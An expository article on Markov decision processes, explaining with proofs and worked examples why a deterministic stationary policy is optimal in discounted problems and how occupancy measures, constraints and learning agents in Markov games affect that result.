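# Why a single agent needs no memory in a discounted decision problem, and what changes when other agents are learning

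## What is a stationary policy, and what would it mean to lose nothing by using one?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of one agent that acts repeatedly in an environment that responds partly at random. Operations researchers use MDPs to manage stock and queues. MDPs are also the basic model of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and collecting rewards. A stationary policy is a fixed rule that chooses an action based only on the current state. A central theorem about MDPs is that, if the agent discounts future rewards, some stationary policy earns as much as any policy that uses the whole past.

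The theorem applies to a single agent in an environment whose rules never change. Other agents can break that condition because their later actions may depend on what happened earlier, as they do when the agents learn.

### The model

An MDP consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. Both sets are finite in what follows. At each step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the agent sees the state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$, receives the reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

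In an example from Solan's textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems*, a country's technological level is high, medium or low, which brings in 10, 6 or 2 billion dollars a year. Each year the government invests 2 billion, 1 billion or half a billion. From the medium level, the largest investment raises the country to high with probability 3/5, the middle one keeps it at medium for certain, and the smallest drops it to low with probability 3/5. The reward is income minus investment, so the smallest investment always gives the highest reward this year (5.5 billion at the medium level, against 4 billion for the largest) but tends to reduce income later.

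To trade this year off against later years, the agent adds up its rewards with weights that shrink geometrically. The discounted return is

$$r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t),$$

and the value $V^\pi(s)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the expected return when the process starts in state $s$ and the agent follows $\pi$. If no reward exceeds $M$ in size, no return exceeds $M/(1-\gamma)$, so the infinite sum causes no trouble. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the agent is indifferent between one unit of reward next period and 0.95 units now. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, give another reading of the same formula: the agent cares equally about all rewards, but after each step the process stops with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent does.

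### Policies with and without memory

The history at step $t$ is the list $h_t = (s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t)$. The list can omit past rewards because the states and actions determine them. Policies differ in how much of this list they use.

- A history-dependent policy may use all of it.
- A Markov policy uses only the current state $s_t$ and the time step $t$.
- A stationary policy uses only the current state, so it makes the same choice, or tosses the same weighted coin, every time the process returns to that state.

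Any of these policies may be deterministic, with one action each time, or randomised, with a probability for each action. The classes are nested. A stationary policy is a Markov policy that does not depend on the time, and a Markov policy is a history-dependent policy that depends only on the current state and the time.

Puterman and Chan illustrate the classes on an MDP with two states and two actions in each. In state 1 the agent can "linger", which keeps the process there with probability 0.8 and has an expected reward of 3, or "leave", which always moves it to state 2 and has a reward of 5. In state 2 the agent can "wait", which keeps the process there and has a reward of −5, or "gamble", which returns it to state 1 with probability 0.4 and has an expected reward of 2. "Leave in state 1, gamble in state 2" is a deterministic stationary policy. "Linger at the first step and leave at the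 second", with some similar instruction for state 2, is Markov but not stationary. A policy that, in state 2 at the second step, waits if the process began in state 1 and gambles if it began in state 2 is neither stationary nor Markov.

This example has four deterministic stationary policies, since there are two choices in state 1 and two in state 2. In general, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ when every state offers the same actions. The number of policies in the other classes grows with the number of steps, because a Markov policy has a separate rule for each step and a history-dependent policy has an instruction for each history. There are 2 possible histories at the first step, 8 at the second and 32 at the third.

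| Steps | Deterministic stationary | Deterministic Markov | Deterministic history-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 | about 4.4 trillion |

The last column is somewhat inflated. Two of the eight histories at the second step cannot occur, because leaving and waiting both lead to state 2 for certain. A policy on this definition also includes instructions for what to do after actions it would never have taken, a redundancy that Solan points out in *Markov Decision Problems*. But trimming doesn't change the picture much: with no last step, there are infinitely many deterministic Markov policies and infinitely many history-dependent ones, and still four deterministic stationary ones. (Randomised stationary policies are infinite in number too, but tamely so. Two probabilities, one per state, pin each of them down.)

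### The claim

Suppose the two-state process runs for ever with $\gamma = 0.9$. The value of a stationary policy then comes from two linear equations. For "leave, gamble" they are $V(1) = 5 + 0.9\,V(2)$ and $V(2) = 2 + 0.9\,(0.4\,V(1) + 0.6\,V(2))$. Solving the corresponding pair for each of the four policies gives:

| In state 1 | In state 2 | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
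| linger | wait | −21.4 | −50.0 |
| leave | wait | −40.0 | −50.0 |
| linger | gamble | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| leave | gamble | 30.1 | 27.9 |

"Leave, gamble" has the highest expected return in both columns. The theorem implies that no policy outside the table beats it either. An agent might gamble until it fails three times in a row, wait a while, then start again. Or it might switch rules on a schedule, or toss coins whose bias depends on the whole history. None of these policies has an expected return above 30.1 from state 1 or 27.9 from state 2.

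In general, for every MDP with finitely many states and actions and every $\gamma < 1$, there is a deterministic stationary policy $\pi^*$ such that

$$V^{\pi^*}(s) = \sup_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all history-dependent policies, randomised ones included. This is what it means to lose nothing. The agent gives up its memory, its clock and its coins all at once, and its expected return stays at the best achievable level. Wu (2023), in lecture slides at MIT, takes these up one at a time, asking first whether Markov policies suffice, then stationary ones, then deterministic ones.

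The theorem provides one stationary policy that is best from every starting state. The result would be weaker if each starting state had its own best stationary policy, since the agent would then have to remember where it started. Jamieson, in slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, calls the theorem surprising because the supremum is taken over such a large class of policies, yet a policy that depends only on the current state attains it.

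Policies with memory can tie with $\pi^*$, so an optimal policy need not be stationary. The theorem also covers only expected discounted return, which depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure (the expected discounted number of times it visits each state-action pair). It doesn't apply to an agent that also cares about, for example, the risk of a very bad run. And although $\pi^*$ itself needs no memory, an agent that starts out not knowing $P$ and $r$ has to use its past experience to find a good rule.

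Solan credits the proof to a 1965 paper by the statistician David Blackwell. Puterman and Chan cite a 1962 paper in which Blackwell had already proved that some stationary policy is optimal in discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. In *The Fundamental Theorem*, online lecture notes from RL Theory, Szepesvári calls the result the Fundamental Theorem of MDPs but concedes that the name isn't quite standard.

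The theorem reduces the search for a best policy to a search over finite tables with one action per state. Without it, the search would be over functions of histories, and a computer could not even write down a typical candidate, because storage grows exponentially with the number of steps and the description may never end if the process is endless. An MDP with 100 states and 10 actions still has $10^{100}$ tables, too many to try one by one, but each table has only 100 entries. As the RL Theory notes explain, dynamic programming (a family of methods that keep track of the value of each state) finds an optimal table in time polynomial in $|S|$, $|A|$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

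### Two slippery words

"Stationary" can describe a policy or an environment, and the two uses are easy to confuse because they appear in the same discussions. A stationary policy doesn't change with time, while a stationary environment has transition probabilities and rewards that don't change with time. An agent can therefore follow a stationary policy in a non-stationary environment, or the other way round. Puterman and Chan use the word both ways within a single chapter, where the context makes the meaning clear. Work on several agents mostly uses it to describe environments. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys the problems of agents that learn side by side. The non-stationarity in its title comes from the agents continually changing their policies, which changes each agent's surroundings.

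"Markovian" is worse, because authors define it differently even when they are all describing policies. In Farina's *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (2024), a Markovian policy depends on the state and the time, and a stationary one on the state alone, which matches the definitions above. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), a Markovian policy depends on the current state alone, which is what Farina calls stationary. Szepesvári avoids the problem by saying "memoryless". Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, warn that "there is no standard terminology for policies", and add that authors don't agree on whether "stationary" rules out randomisation. It is therefore worth checking the definition before relying on a theorem about "Markovian policies".

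The "Markov" in "Markov decision process" describes the environment, not the agent's behaviour. If the agent follows a history-dependent policy, the sequence of states need not be a Markov chain, even though the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

### More than one agent

A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends the MDP to several agents. All of them see the state and act at the same time, and the next state depends on all their actions. Each agent has its own reward function, which also depends on everyone's actions, and tries to maximise its own discounted return. In a two-country version of Solan's example, each country's technological level might depend on both governments' research budgets. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Because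 a Markov game with one player is an MDP, many experts also regard Shapley's paper as the first study of MDPs, according to Feinberg and Shwartz.

In a game, an agent's best policy depends on how the others behave. A policy $\pi_i$ is a best response to the others' policies $\pi_{-i}$ if it maximises agent $i$'s expected discounted return $u_i$ given those policies, meaning that $u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) \ge u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})$ for every alternative $\pi_i'$. Farina lets the alternatives include policies with memory, so a stationary best response must do at least as well as every policy in the same large class that $\pi^*$ is compared with in the single-agent theorem. If the others keep to fixed stationary policies, agent $i$ faces a single-agent problem, called the induced MDP. The definition also applies when the others do something more complicated.

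One such complication is learning. A learning rule takes an agent's current policy and whatever the agent has just seen, done and received, and returns a new policy. A crude rule would make an action a little more likely in a given state whenever it earned a higher reward than usual there. A learner may hold a stationary policy at every step and still behave in a history-dependent way over the whole course of play, because its policy at step 1,000 depends on the previous 999 steps. Another agent in the same game can influence those steps through its own actions, and so influence which policy it will later face.

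## Why can a policy with memory be replaced by one without it?

For any history-dependent policy $\pi$ and any starting distribution $\mu$, where $\mu(s)$ is the probability that the process begins in state $s$, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected discounted return. We can construct it by removing the policy's dependence on history, then its dependence on time. The resulting policy is only guaranteed to match $\pi$ when the process starts from $\mu$, so showing that a single stationary policy is best from every start takes a further argument, based on Bellman's equation.

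### Taking away the history

In the earlier two-state process from Puterman and Chan, leaving state 1 always succeeds and gambling in state 2 succeeds with probability 0.4. Suppose the process is equally likely to begin in either state. At the first step, the agent leaves if it is in state 1 and gambles if it is in state 2. At the second step, it leaves if it is in state 1. If it is in state 2, it waits if the process began in state 1 and gambles if the process began in state 2.

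The process is in state 2 at the second step with probability 0.8. Runs that began in state 1 contribute 0.5 of this, and in those the agent waits. Runs that began in state 2 and had a failed gamble contribute the other 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and in those the agent gambles again. So the probability that the agent waits, given only that the process is in state 2 at the second step, is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. In that state and at that step, the replacement policy waits with probability 0.625 and gambles with probability 0.375, wherever the process began.

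Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, did this for every state and every time step. Their replacement is the Markov policy

$$m_t(a \mid s) = \Pr{}^{\pi}(a_t = a \mid s_t = s),$$

where $\Pr^\pi$ is the probability when the agent follows $\pi$ from the given start. If $\pi$ never reaches $s$ at time $t$, any choice of $m_t(\cdot \mid s)$ will do. The claim is that $m$ and $\pi$ have the same state-action probabilities at every time:

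$$\Pr{}^{m}(s_t = s, a_t = a) = \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t = s, a_t = a) \quad \text{for all } t, s, a.$$

The proof is by induction on $t$. At $t=0$ both policies face the same distribution $\mu$ over states, and $m_0$ picks actions with the same probabilities as $\pi$ by construction. Now suppose the claim holds at time $t$. Write $h$ for a history up to time $t$ and $s(h)$ for its last state. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
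\Pr{}^{\pi}(s_{t+1}=s') &= \sum_{h,a} \Pr{}^{\pi}(h_t=h, a_t=a)\,\Pr(s_{t+1}=s' \mid h_t=h, a_t=a) \\
&= \sum_{h,a} \Pr{}^{\pi}(h_t=h, a_t=a)\,P(s' \mid s(h),a) \qquad \text{(Markov property)} \\
&= \sum_{s,a} \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t=s, a_t=a)\,P(s' \mid s,a).
\end{aligned}$$

The last line depends on the policy only through its state-action probabilities at time $t$. The same calculation for $m$ gives the same expression, and those probabilities agree by assumption, so the two policies reach $s'$ at time $t+1$ with equal probability. Once there, $m$ picks each action with the same probability as $\pi$ does, by construction, so the claim holds at time $t+1$. Mansour (1999), in *Markovian Policy*, a page of lecture notes, summarises the argument by saying that equal distributions over states, followed by equally randomised actions, lead to equal distributions over the next states.

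Only the second line uses the Markov property, and the argument needs it. The property lets the sum group together all histories that end in the same state. In the example, both policies gamble in state 2 at the second step with total probability 0.3, so both are in state 1 at the third step with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Under the original policy, all the gambling happens in runs that began in state 2, whereas under the replacement, more than half of it (0.1875 out of 0.3) happens in runs that began in state 1. This doesn't matter here because a gamble succeeds with probability 0.4 whatever came before, but it would matter if the odds depended on the starting state. The second line no longer holds when other agents in the environment are learning.

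Nothing in the induction mentions rewards or discounting. The Markov replacement therefore has the same expected reward as the original at each separate step, and the same expected total however the steps are weighted. Derman and Strauch weren't even working on discounted problems. They cared about long-run averages under constraints, for which earlier work had constructed problems whose optimal rule is not stationary, and they showed that a rule using the state and the time is still enough. (They call such a rule "memoryless", the word that the RL Theory notes use for a stationary policy.)

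The replacement may need to be random even when the original policy is deterministic. In the example, $m$ picks its action at random in state 2 because it replaces a deterministic policy that behaved differently in two groups of runs.

### Counting discounted visits

The occupancy measure of $\pi$ adds up the state-action probabilities over time, with the discount factor as the weight:

$$\nu^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t=s, a_t=a).$$

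Its total over all pairs is $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ every policy has ten discounted visits to spread around. Each visit to $(s,a)$ has reward $r(s,a)$, and the expected return from the start $\mu$ is therefore

$$V^\pi(\mu) = \sum_{s,a} \nu^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Reordering the sum and the expectation in this way is safe because the rewards are bounded and the weights shrink geometrically.

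Visits have to balance. Write $\nu^\pi(s) = \sum_a \nu^\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted visits to a state, whatever the action. Multiply the last line of the induction by $\gamma^{t+1}$, sum over all $t \ge 0$, and add the term for time 0, which is $\mu(s')$. The result is the flow equation:

$$\nu^\pi(s') = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \nu^\pi(s,a).$$

The discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted inflow from all states, including that one. The equation holds for every policy, with or without memory.

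For the stationary policy "leave, gamble", started in state 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$, the flow equations are

$$\nu(1) = 1 + 0.36\,\nu(2), \qquad \nu(2) = 0.9\,\nu(1) + 0.54\,\nu(2).$$

The solution is about 3.38 visits to state 1 and 6.62 to state 2, ten in all. The return is therefore 5 × 3.38 + 2 × 6.62, or about 30.1, which agrees with the value equations.

### Taking away the clock

The stationary replacement chooses each action in proportion to its share of the discounted visits to the state:

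$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\nu^\pi(s,a)}{\nu^\pi(s)} \quad \text{if } \nu^\pi(s) > 0,$$

with any choice allowed in states that $\pi$ never visits. Equivalently, $\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ is a weighted average of the time-dependent rules $m_t(\cdot \mid s)$. The weight on time $t$ is $\gamma^t$ times the probability of being in $s$ at that time.

It isn't obvious that this works, because an agent following $\bar\pi$ visits states at different times than before and might also visit them in different overall amounts. The RL Theory notes define $\bar\pi$ and leave the remaining algebra to the reader, which goes as follows.

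By the definition of $\bar\pi$, the original occupancy satisfies $\nu^\pi(s,a) = \nu^\pi(s)\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)$. Put this into the flow equation, and write $\bar P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s) P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under $\bar\pi$. Then the state visits $x(s) = \nu^\pi(s)$ solve the linear system

$$x(s') = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_s x(s)\, \bar P(s' \mid s).$$

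The new policy's own state visits $y(s) = \nu^{\bar\pi}(s)$ solve the same system, because the flow equation holds for $\bar\pi$ as well and $\bar\pi$ always uses the same action probabilities in $s$. Let $d = x - y$. Subtracting one copy of the system from the other removes $\mu$ and leaves $d(s') = \gamma \sum_s d(s) \bar P(s' \mid s)$. Now take absolute values and add up over $s'$. Since the probabilities $\bar P(s' \mid s)$ sum to one over $s'$,

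$$\sum_{s'} |d(s')| \;\le\; \gamma \sum_s |d(s)|.$$

Since $\gamma < 1$, a finite non-negative $d$ can satisfy $d \le \gamma d$ only if $d = 0$. The system therefore has only one solution, and the two policies visit every state equally often. Multiplying each state's visit frequency by $\bar\pi(a \mid s)$ shows that they also choose each action in each state equally often, so they have the same expected return whatever the rewards are.

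The discount factor matters in this step in a way it didn't in the previous one, because if $\gamma$ were 1, the inequality would mean only that a number is at most itself.

The same algebra shows that any non-negative numbers $\nu(s,a)$ that satisfy the flow equation are the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, so a planner can search over such numbers instead of over policies. The return and the constraints are both linear in these numbers, so the search is a linear program, which standard methods can solve quickly. The return is usually a nonlinear function of the policy's own probabilities. The RL Theory notes illustrate this with two states and one real choice, which the agent makes with probability $p$. The return contains the term $p/(1-\gamma p)$ when written in terms of $p$, but it is a weighted sum of the occupancies.

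### Loop once, then stop

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* states the equality as a theorem about collected data. For a policy with memory, there is a policy without memory whose transitions have the same discounted distribution. The paper's example has one state and two actions, "loop", which stays in the state, and "stop", which ends the process. The policy loops $n$ times and then stops, which a stationary policy cannot do because it cannot count the loops.

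With $n = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent loops at time 0 and stops at time 1, so looping has occupancy 1, stopping has occupancy 0.9, and the state has occupancy 1.9. (The other 8.1 of the total discounted occupancy of 10 comes after the agent stops.) The stationary replacement loops with probability 1/1.9, about 0.526, on every visit to the state. This is slightly above one half because the stop happens one step later than the loop and is therefore discounted more.

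The replacement may stop at once or loop many times. The probability that it is still running at time $t$ is $0.526^t$.

| Time | Discount weight | Still running: original | Still running: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.277 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0 | 0.077 |
| All times, discounted | | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The replacement's later visits make up for those it loses at time 1. Of its 1.9 discounted visits, a share of 0.526 are loops and the rest are stops, so its occupancies are 1 for looping and 0.9 for stopping, the same as the original's. If a loop has a reward of 3 and a stop has a reward of 10, both policies have an expected return of 3 + 9 = 12.

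### What the replacement does not preserve

As the table shows, the clockless policy matches the discounted total of visits but, unlike the Markov policy, does not match the probabilities at each time. The match in totals also holds only for the discount factor used to compute the policy. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the policy that loops with probability 0.526 has an occupancy of about 0.71 for looping, while the policy that loops once and then stops still has an occupancy of 1.

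The distribution of whole trajectories changes too. The original policy always loops once and then stops. The replacement does so only about a quarter of the time. It stops immediately with probability 0.474 and loops at least three times with probability 0.146.

So the two policies' returns can have the same mean but different spreads. Suppose each loop has a reward of 1 and stopping has a reward of 0. The original policy's return is then 1 on every run. The replacement's return also averages 1, but its variance is about 1.57, and nearly half the runs have a return of 0.

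Replacing a policy with a stationary one can also reduce the variance of the return. Consider a never-ending process with one state and two actions, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. An agent tosses a fair coin at the first step to choose an action, then repeats that action forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is either 10 or 0, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. The stationary replacement tosses the coin again at every step, so its return also has a mean of 5 but a variance of only about 1.3. This difference would matter a great deal to a risk-averse agent, but the occupancy measure is the same for both policies, 5 for each action.

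Some objectives other than risk have the same problem. A common aim in exploration is to spread visits as evenly as possible, and evenness is not a linear function of occupancy. The two coin-tossing policies tie if we average the visits over many runs and then score their evenness, but if we score each run separately and then average the scores, the policy that repeats its first action does as badly as possible. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies the case in which the agent gets a single run. It recasts the task as an "occupancy MDP" and plans by tree search during the run.

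Equality can also fail from other starting distributions, because the construction depends on $\mu$. In the example with 0.625, if the process always began in state 1, the replacement would always wait in state 2 at the second step, and if it always began in state 2, the replacement would always gamble there. The RL Theory notes leave it to the reader to find a policy with memory whose values no single stationary policy can match from every state. In the two-state process, one such policy follows "leave, gamble" for ever if the process began in state 1 and waits for ever if it began in state 2. Its value is 30.1 from state 1 and −50 from state 2. A stationary policy with a value of −50 from state 2 must always wait there, since waiting has the lowest reward in the process, and its value from state 1 is then at most −21.4.

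For any one start, the construction still gives each policy with memory a stationary equivalent that does as well, so the best stationary policies do as well as the best policies of any kind. It leaves open whether the same stationary policy is best from different starts.

Many reinforcement-learning programs train in episodes, restarting the process each time it ends. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* notes that a policy that carries memory from one episode to the next has no constant occupancy measure. In the looping example, an agent might loop once in the first episode, twice in the second and three times in the third, so the occupancy of looping would be 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. Each episode has its own stationary replacement, but no single one works for all of them. The same limit applies to an agent that learns from episode to episode.

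### Infinite state spaces and constraints

With countably many states the proof is the same, with infinite series in place of finite sums. With a continuum of states, such as the exact level of a water reservoir, the division in the definition of $\bar\pi$ can fail, because a single state may have an occupancy of zero even though the process is always in some state. The remedy is to define $\bar\pi$ by averages over sets of states. It is the conditional distribution of the action given the state, which satisfies

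$$\nu^\pi(B \times D) = \int_B \bar\pi(D \mid s)\, \nu^\pi(ds)$$

for every (measurable) set of states $B$ and set of actions $D$.

Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, credit the proof to a 1988 paper by Borkar. Borkar wrote it for countable state spaces, but they observe that it also covers Borel spaces, a broad class that includes the real line. It does so because it does not assume that transition probabilities vary continuously.

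Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, acknowledge that textbooks have contained the countable case for decades, and present the extension to continuous spaces as their main contribution. But Feinberg and colleagues had already cited a 1997 book by Piunovskiy for the result on Borel spaces, so the extension is older, at least for discounted problems. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, call the equality well known and give references for countable, Borel and general measurable state spaces. Their process has no discount factor but reaches a final set of states in finite expected time under every policy. This covers discounting, which is equivalent to a fixed chance of ending after each step. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes found that the equality can fail where occupancies can be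 infinite.

Extending the result to constraints is easier than extending it to extra states. A constrained problem has several reward functions, and the agent maximises the expected discounted total of one while keeping the totals of the others above set levels. In one of the examples from Feinberg and colleagues, an agent consumes from a stock of a resource, and the authorities require the discounted sum of the logarithm of the stock to stay above a minimum. Each expected discounted total is a weighted sum of occupancies, and the memoryless policy has the same occupancies as the original. It therefore meets the constraints exactly when the original does, and gives the same value for the main objective.

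But the agent may now need its coin. Go back to the process with actions A and B, and suppose that each A also causes one unit of pollution, with a limit of 5 on the expected discounted total. Always choosing A pollutes twice as much as the limit allows, and always choosing B earns nothing. Choosing each with probability 1/2 at every step earns 5 and just meets the limit. No deterministic stationary policy can do that. (An agent with a clock could manage without a coin, since some fixed schedule of As and Bs has a discounted total of exactly 5.)

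Little randomness is needed. Feinberg and colleagues show that with $m$ constraints, under suitable continuity conditions, some optimal policy has an occupancy measure that is a weighted average of those of at most $m+1$ deterministic stationary policies. In the pollution example, these policies are "always A" and "always B", weighted equally. The agent can achieve this average by drawing one of the policies at the start and sticking to it, which Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau recommend as very easy to do. It can also randomise at each visit with probabilities that depend on the state, which *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) calls a "chattering" policy. The two coin-tossing agents from before use these two methods, and they have equal occupancies but very different variances.

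Some continuous problems do not require even this much randomness. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, consider processes in which no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. They prove that, for a fixed starting distribution and finitely many criteria, any policy can be replaced by a deterministic stationary policy with the same value on every criterion. Loosely speaking, the agent can choose its actions using fine detail in the state, such as a distant decimal place of the stock level, instead of flipping a coin.

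## Why is one deterministic rule best from every starting state?

The best action in a state depends on the immediate reward and on how much the agent can earn from the states that may come next. In an MDP, neither depends on how the agent reached the current state. *Markov Decision Problems* uses this to argue informally that the agent needs no memory. Suppose an optimal policy acts differently after two histories that end in the same state. The agent faces the same problem after both, so it can always use whichever continuation has the higher expected return and lose nothing. Repeating this for all histories gives a policy that depends only on the current state.

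There are infinitely many histories, so a full proof along these lines has to show that the endless series of changes converges. Solan therefore gives a different proof, which starts from the values of states instead of a policy.

### Planning one step ahead

Suppose the process will stop after one more step, and the agent will then receive a final payment $v(s')$ that depends on the state $s'$ it ends up in. Its best expected return from state $s$ is

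$$(Tv)(s) = \max_{a} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big\}.$$

The Bellman operator $T$ turns one list of numbers, with an entry for each state, into another. Starting from a list of zeros, $n$ applications of $T$ give the best expected return from each state when $n$ steps remain. The results for the two-state process from Puterman and Chan, with $\gamma = 0.9$, are as follows.

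| Steps left | State 1 | State 2 | Best action in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | leave |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.9 | linger |
| 3 | 9.4 | 7.1 | leave |
| No last step (limit) | 30.1 | 27.9 | leave |

With exactly two steps left, the agent should linger and then leave, so knowing how many steps remain can help when there is a deadline. From the third row after the zeros onward, leaving is always best, and after 50 applications both values are within 0.15 of their limits.

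The values converge because $T$ is a contraction, which means that it brings any two lists closer together. Measure the distance between two lists by their largest difference, $\|v-w\| = \max_s |v(s)-w(s)|$. Fix a state $s$ and let $a$ be an action that attains the maximum in $(Tv)(s)$. The same action is available when the final payments are $w$, so $(Tw)(s)$ is at least $r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s')$. Subtracting gives

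$$(Tv)(s) - (Tw)(s) \;\le\; \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(v(s')-w(s')\big) \;\le\; \gamma \|v-w\|.$$

Exchanging $v$ and $w$ gives the same bound in the other direction. Hence $\|Tv-Tw\| \le \gamma\|v-w\|$.

Now apply $T$ repeatedly to any list $v$. If the first application moves the list by a distance $c$, the second moves it by at most $\gamma c$, the third by at most $\gamma^2 c$, and so on. After $n$ applications, all the remaining moves together cover at most $\gamma^n c/(1-\gamma)$, so the lists converge to a limit $V^*$. Applying $T$ to the limit leaves it unchanged:

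$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\} \quad \text{for every } s.$$

This is Bellman's equation, and $V^*$ is its only solution. If $W$ also satisfied it, then $\|V^*-W\| = \|TV^*-TW\| \le \gamma\|V^*-W\|$, and since $\gamma < 1$, the distance $\|V^*-W\|$ must be zero.

### No policy earns more than $V^*$

So far, $V^*$ is only the solution of an equation. To connect it with policies, take any history-dependent policy $\pi$, randomised or not. For a history $h$ that ends in state $s$, let $W(h)$ be the expected return from that point on if the agent follows $\pi$, with discounting restarted at the end of $h$. This continuation value may differ between histories that end in the same state. Let

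$$G = \sup_h \big\{ W(h) - V^*(s(h)) \big\}$$

be the largest excess of the continuation value over $V^*$, across all histories of all lengths. (It is a supremum because, with infinitely many histories, the excess may approach $G$ without reaching it.) $G$ is finite because neither $W$ nor $V^*$ exceeds $M/(1-\gamma)$ in size, where $M$ is the size of the largest reward.

After history $h$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid h)$, and the process moves to some $s'$. The history is then $h$ followed by $a$ and $s'$, and the continuation value there is at most $V^*(s') + G$, by the definition of $G$. Therefore

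$$\begin{aligned}
W(h) &= \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W(h,a,s') \Big] \\
&\le \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big] + \gamma G \\
&\le V^*(s) + \gamma G.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line holds because an average over actions cannot exceed the maximum, which is $V^*(s)$ by Bellman's equation. So the excess is at most $\gamma G$ after every history. $G$ is the least upper bound on the excess, so $G \le \gamma G$, or $(1-\gamma)G \le 0$. Since $\gamma < 1$, $G$ cannot be positive. So no policy has an expected return above $V^*(s)$ when the process starts in $s$.

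The policy's memory enters the calculation only through $\pi(a \mid h)$ and $W$. The reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the last state and the action, so one number per state is enough to bound the continuation value after every history.

Other proofs reach the same bound. Solan compares $V^*$ with the expected rewards one step at a time, then adds up the discounted differences, and all but the first term cancel. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* stop the process after $T$ steps, use the known result for problems with a last step, and show that the omitted rewards are worth at most $\gamma^T M/(1-\gamma)$.

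The argument with $G$ also works for any list $u$ that satisfies the inequality $u(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, u(s')$ for every state and action, even if $u$ doesn't solve Bellman's equation. Every such $u$ is an upper bound on what any policy can earn, which makes upper bounds easy to check. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, lists this result among the main ones in Blackwell's 1965 paper. In the two-state process, suppose $u = (32, 30)$. In state 1, the right-hand side is 31.4 for lingering and 32 for leaving, neither above 32. In state 2, it is 22 for waiting and 29.7 for gambling, neither above 30. So no policy, no matter how it uses memory, earns more than 32 from state 1 or 30 from state 2. Of all the lists that satisfy the inequality, $V^*$ has the smallest total, and a linear program can find it.

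### A rule that earns exactly $V^*$

In each state, let $\pi^*(s)$ be an action that attains the maximum in Bellman's equation. If several do, choose any one of them. For this rule the maximum disappears from the equation, leaving

$$V^*(s) = r(s,\pi^*(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi^*(s))\, V^*(s').$$

The value of $\pi^*$ satisfies the same linear equations, since its return is the current reward plus the discounted return from the next state. By the contraction argument, with the action in each state fixed, these equations have only one solution. So $V^{\pi^*} = V^*$, and the rule attains the upper bound from every state.

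The rule is deterministic because a random choice earns an average of what the individual actions earn, and the best action does at least as well as that average. The same rule is best from every starting state because the best action in a state does not depend on where the process began.

Memory can still affect which of several equally good actions the agent takes. Solan sets as an exercise the result that a policy is optimal from a given start if and only if, after every history that can occur, it chooses only among the maximising actions. It may choose among them at random or alternate between them.

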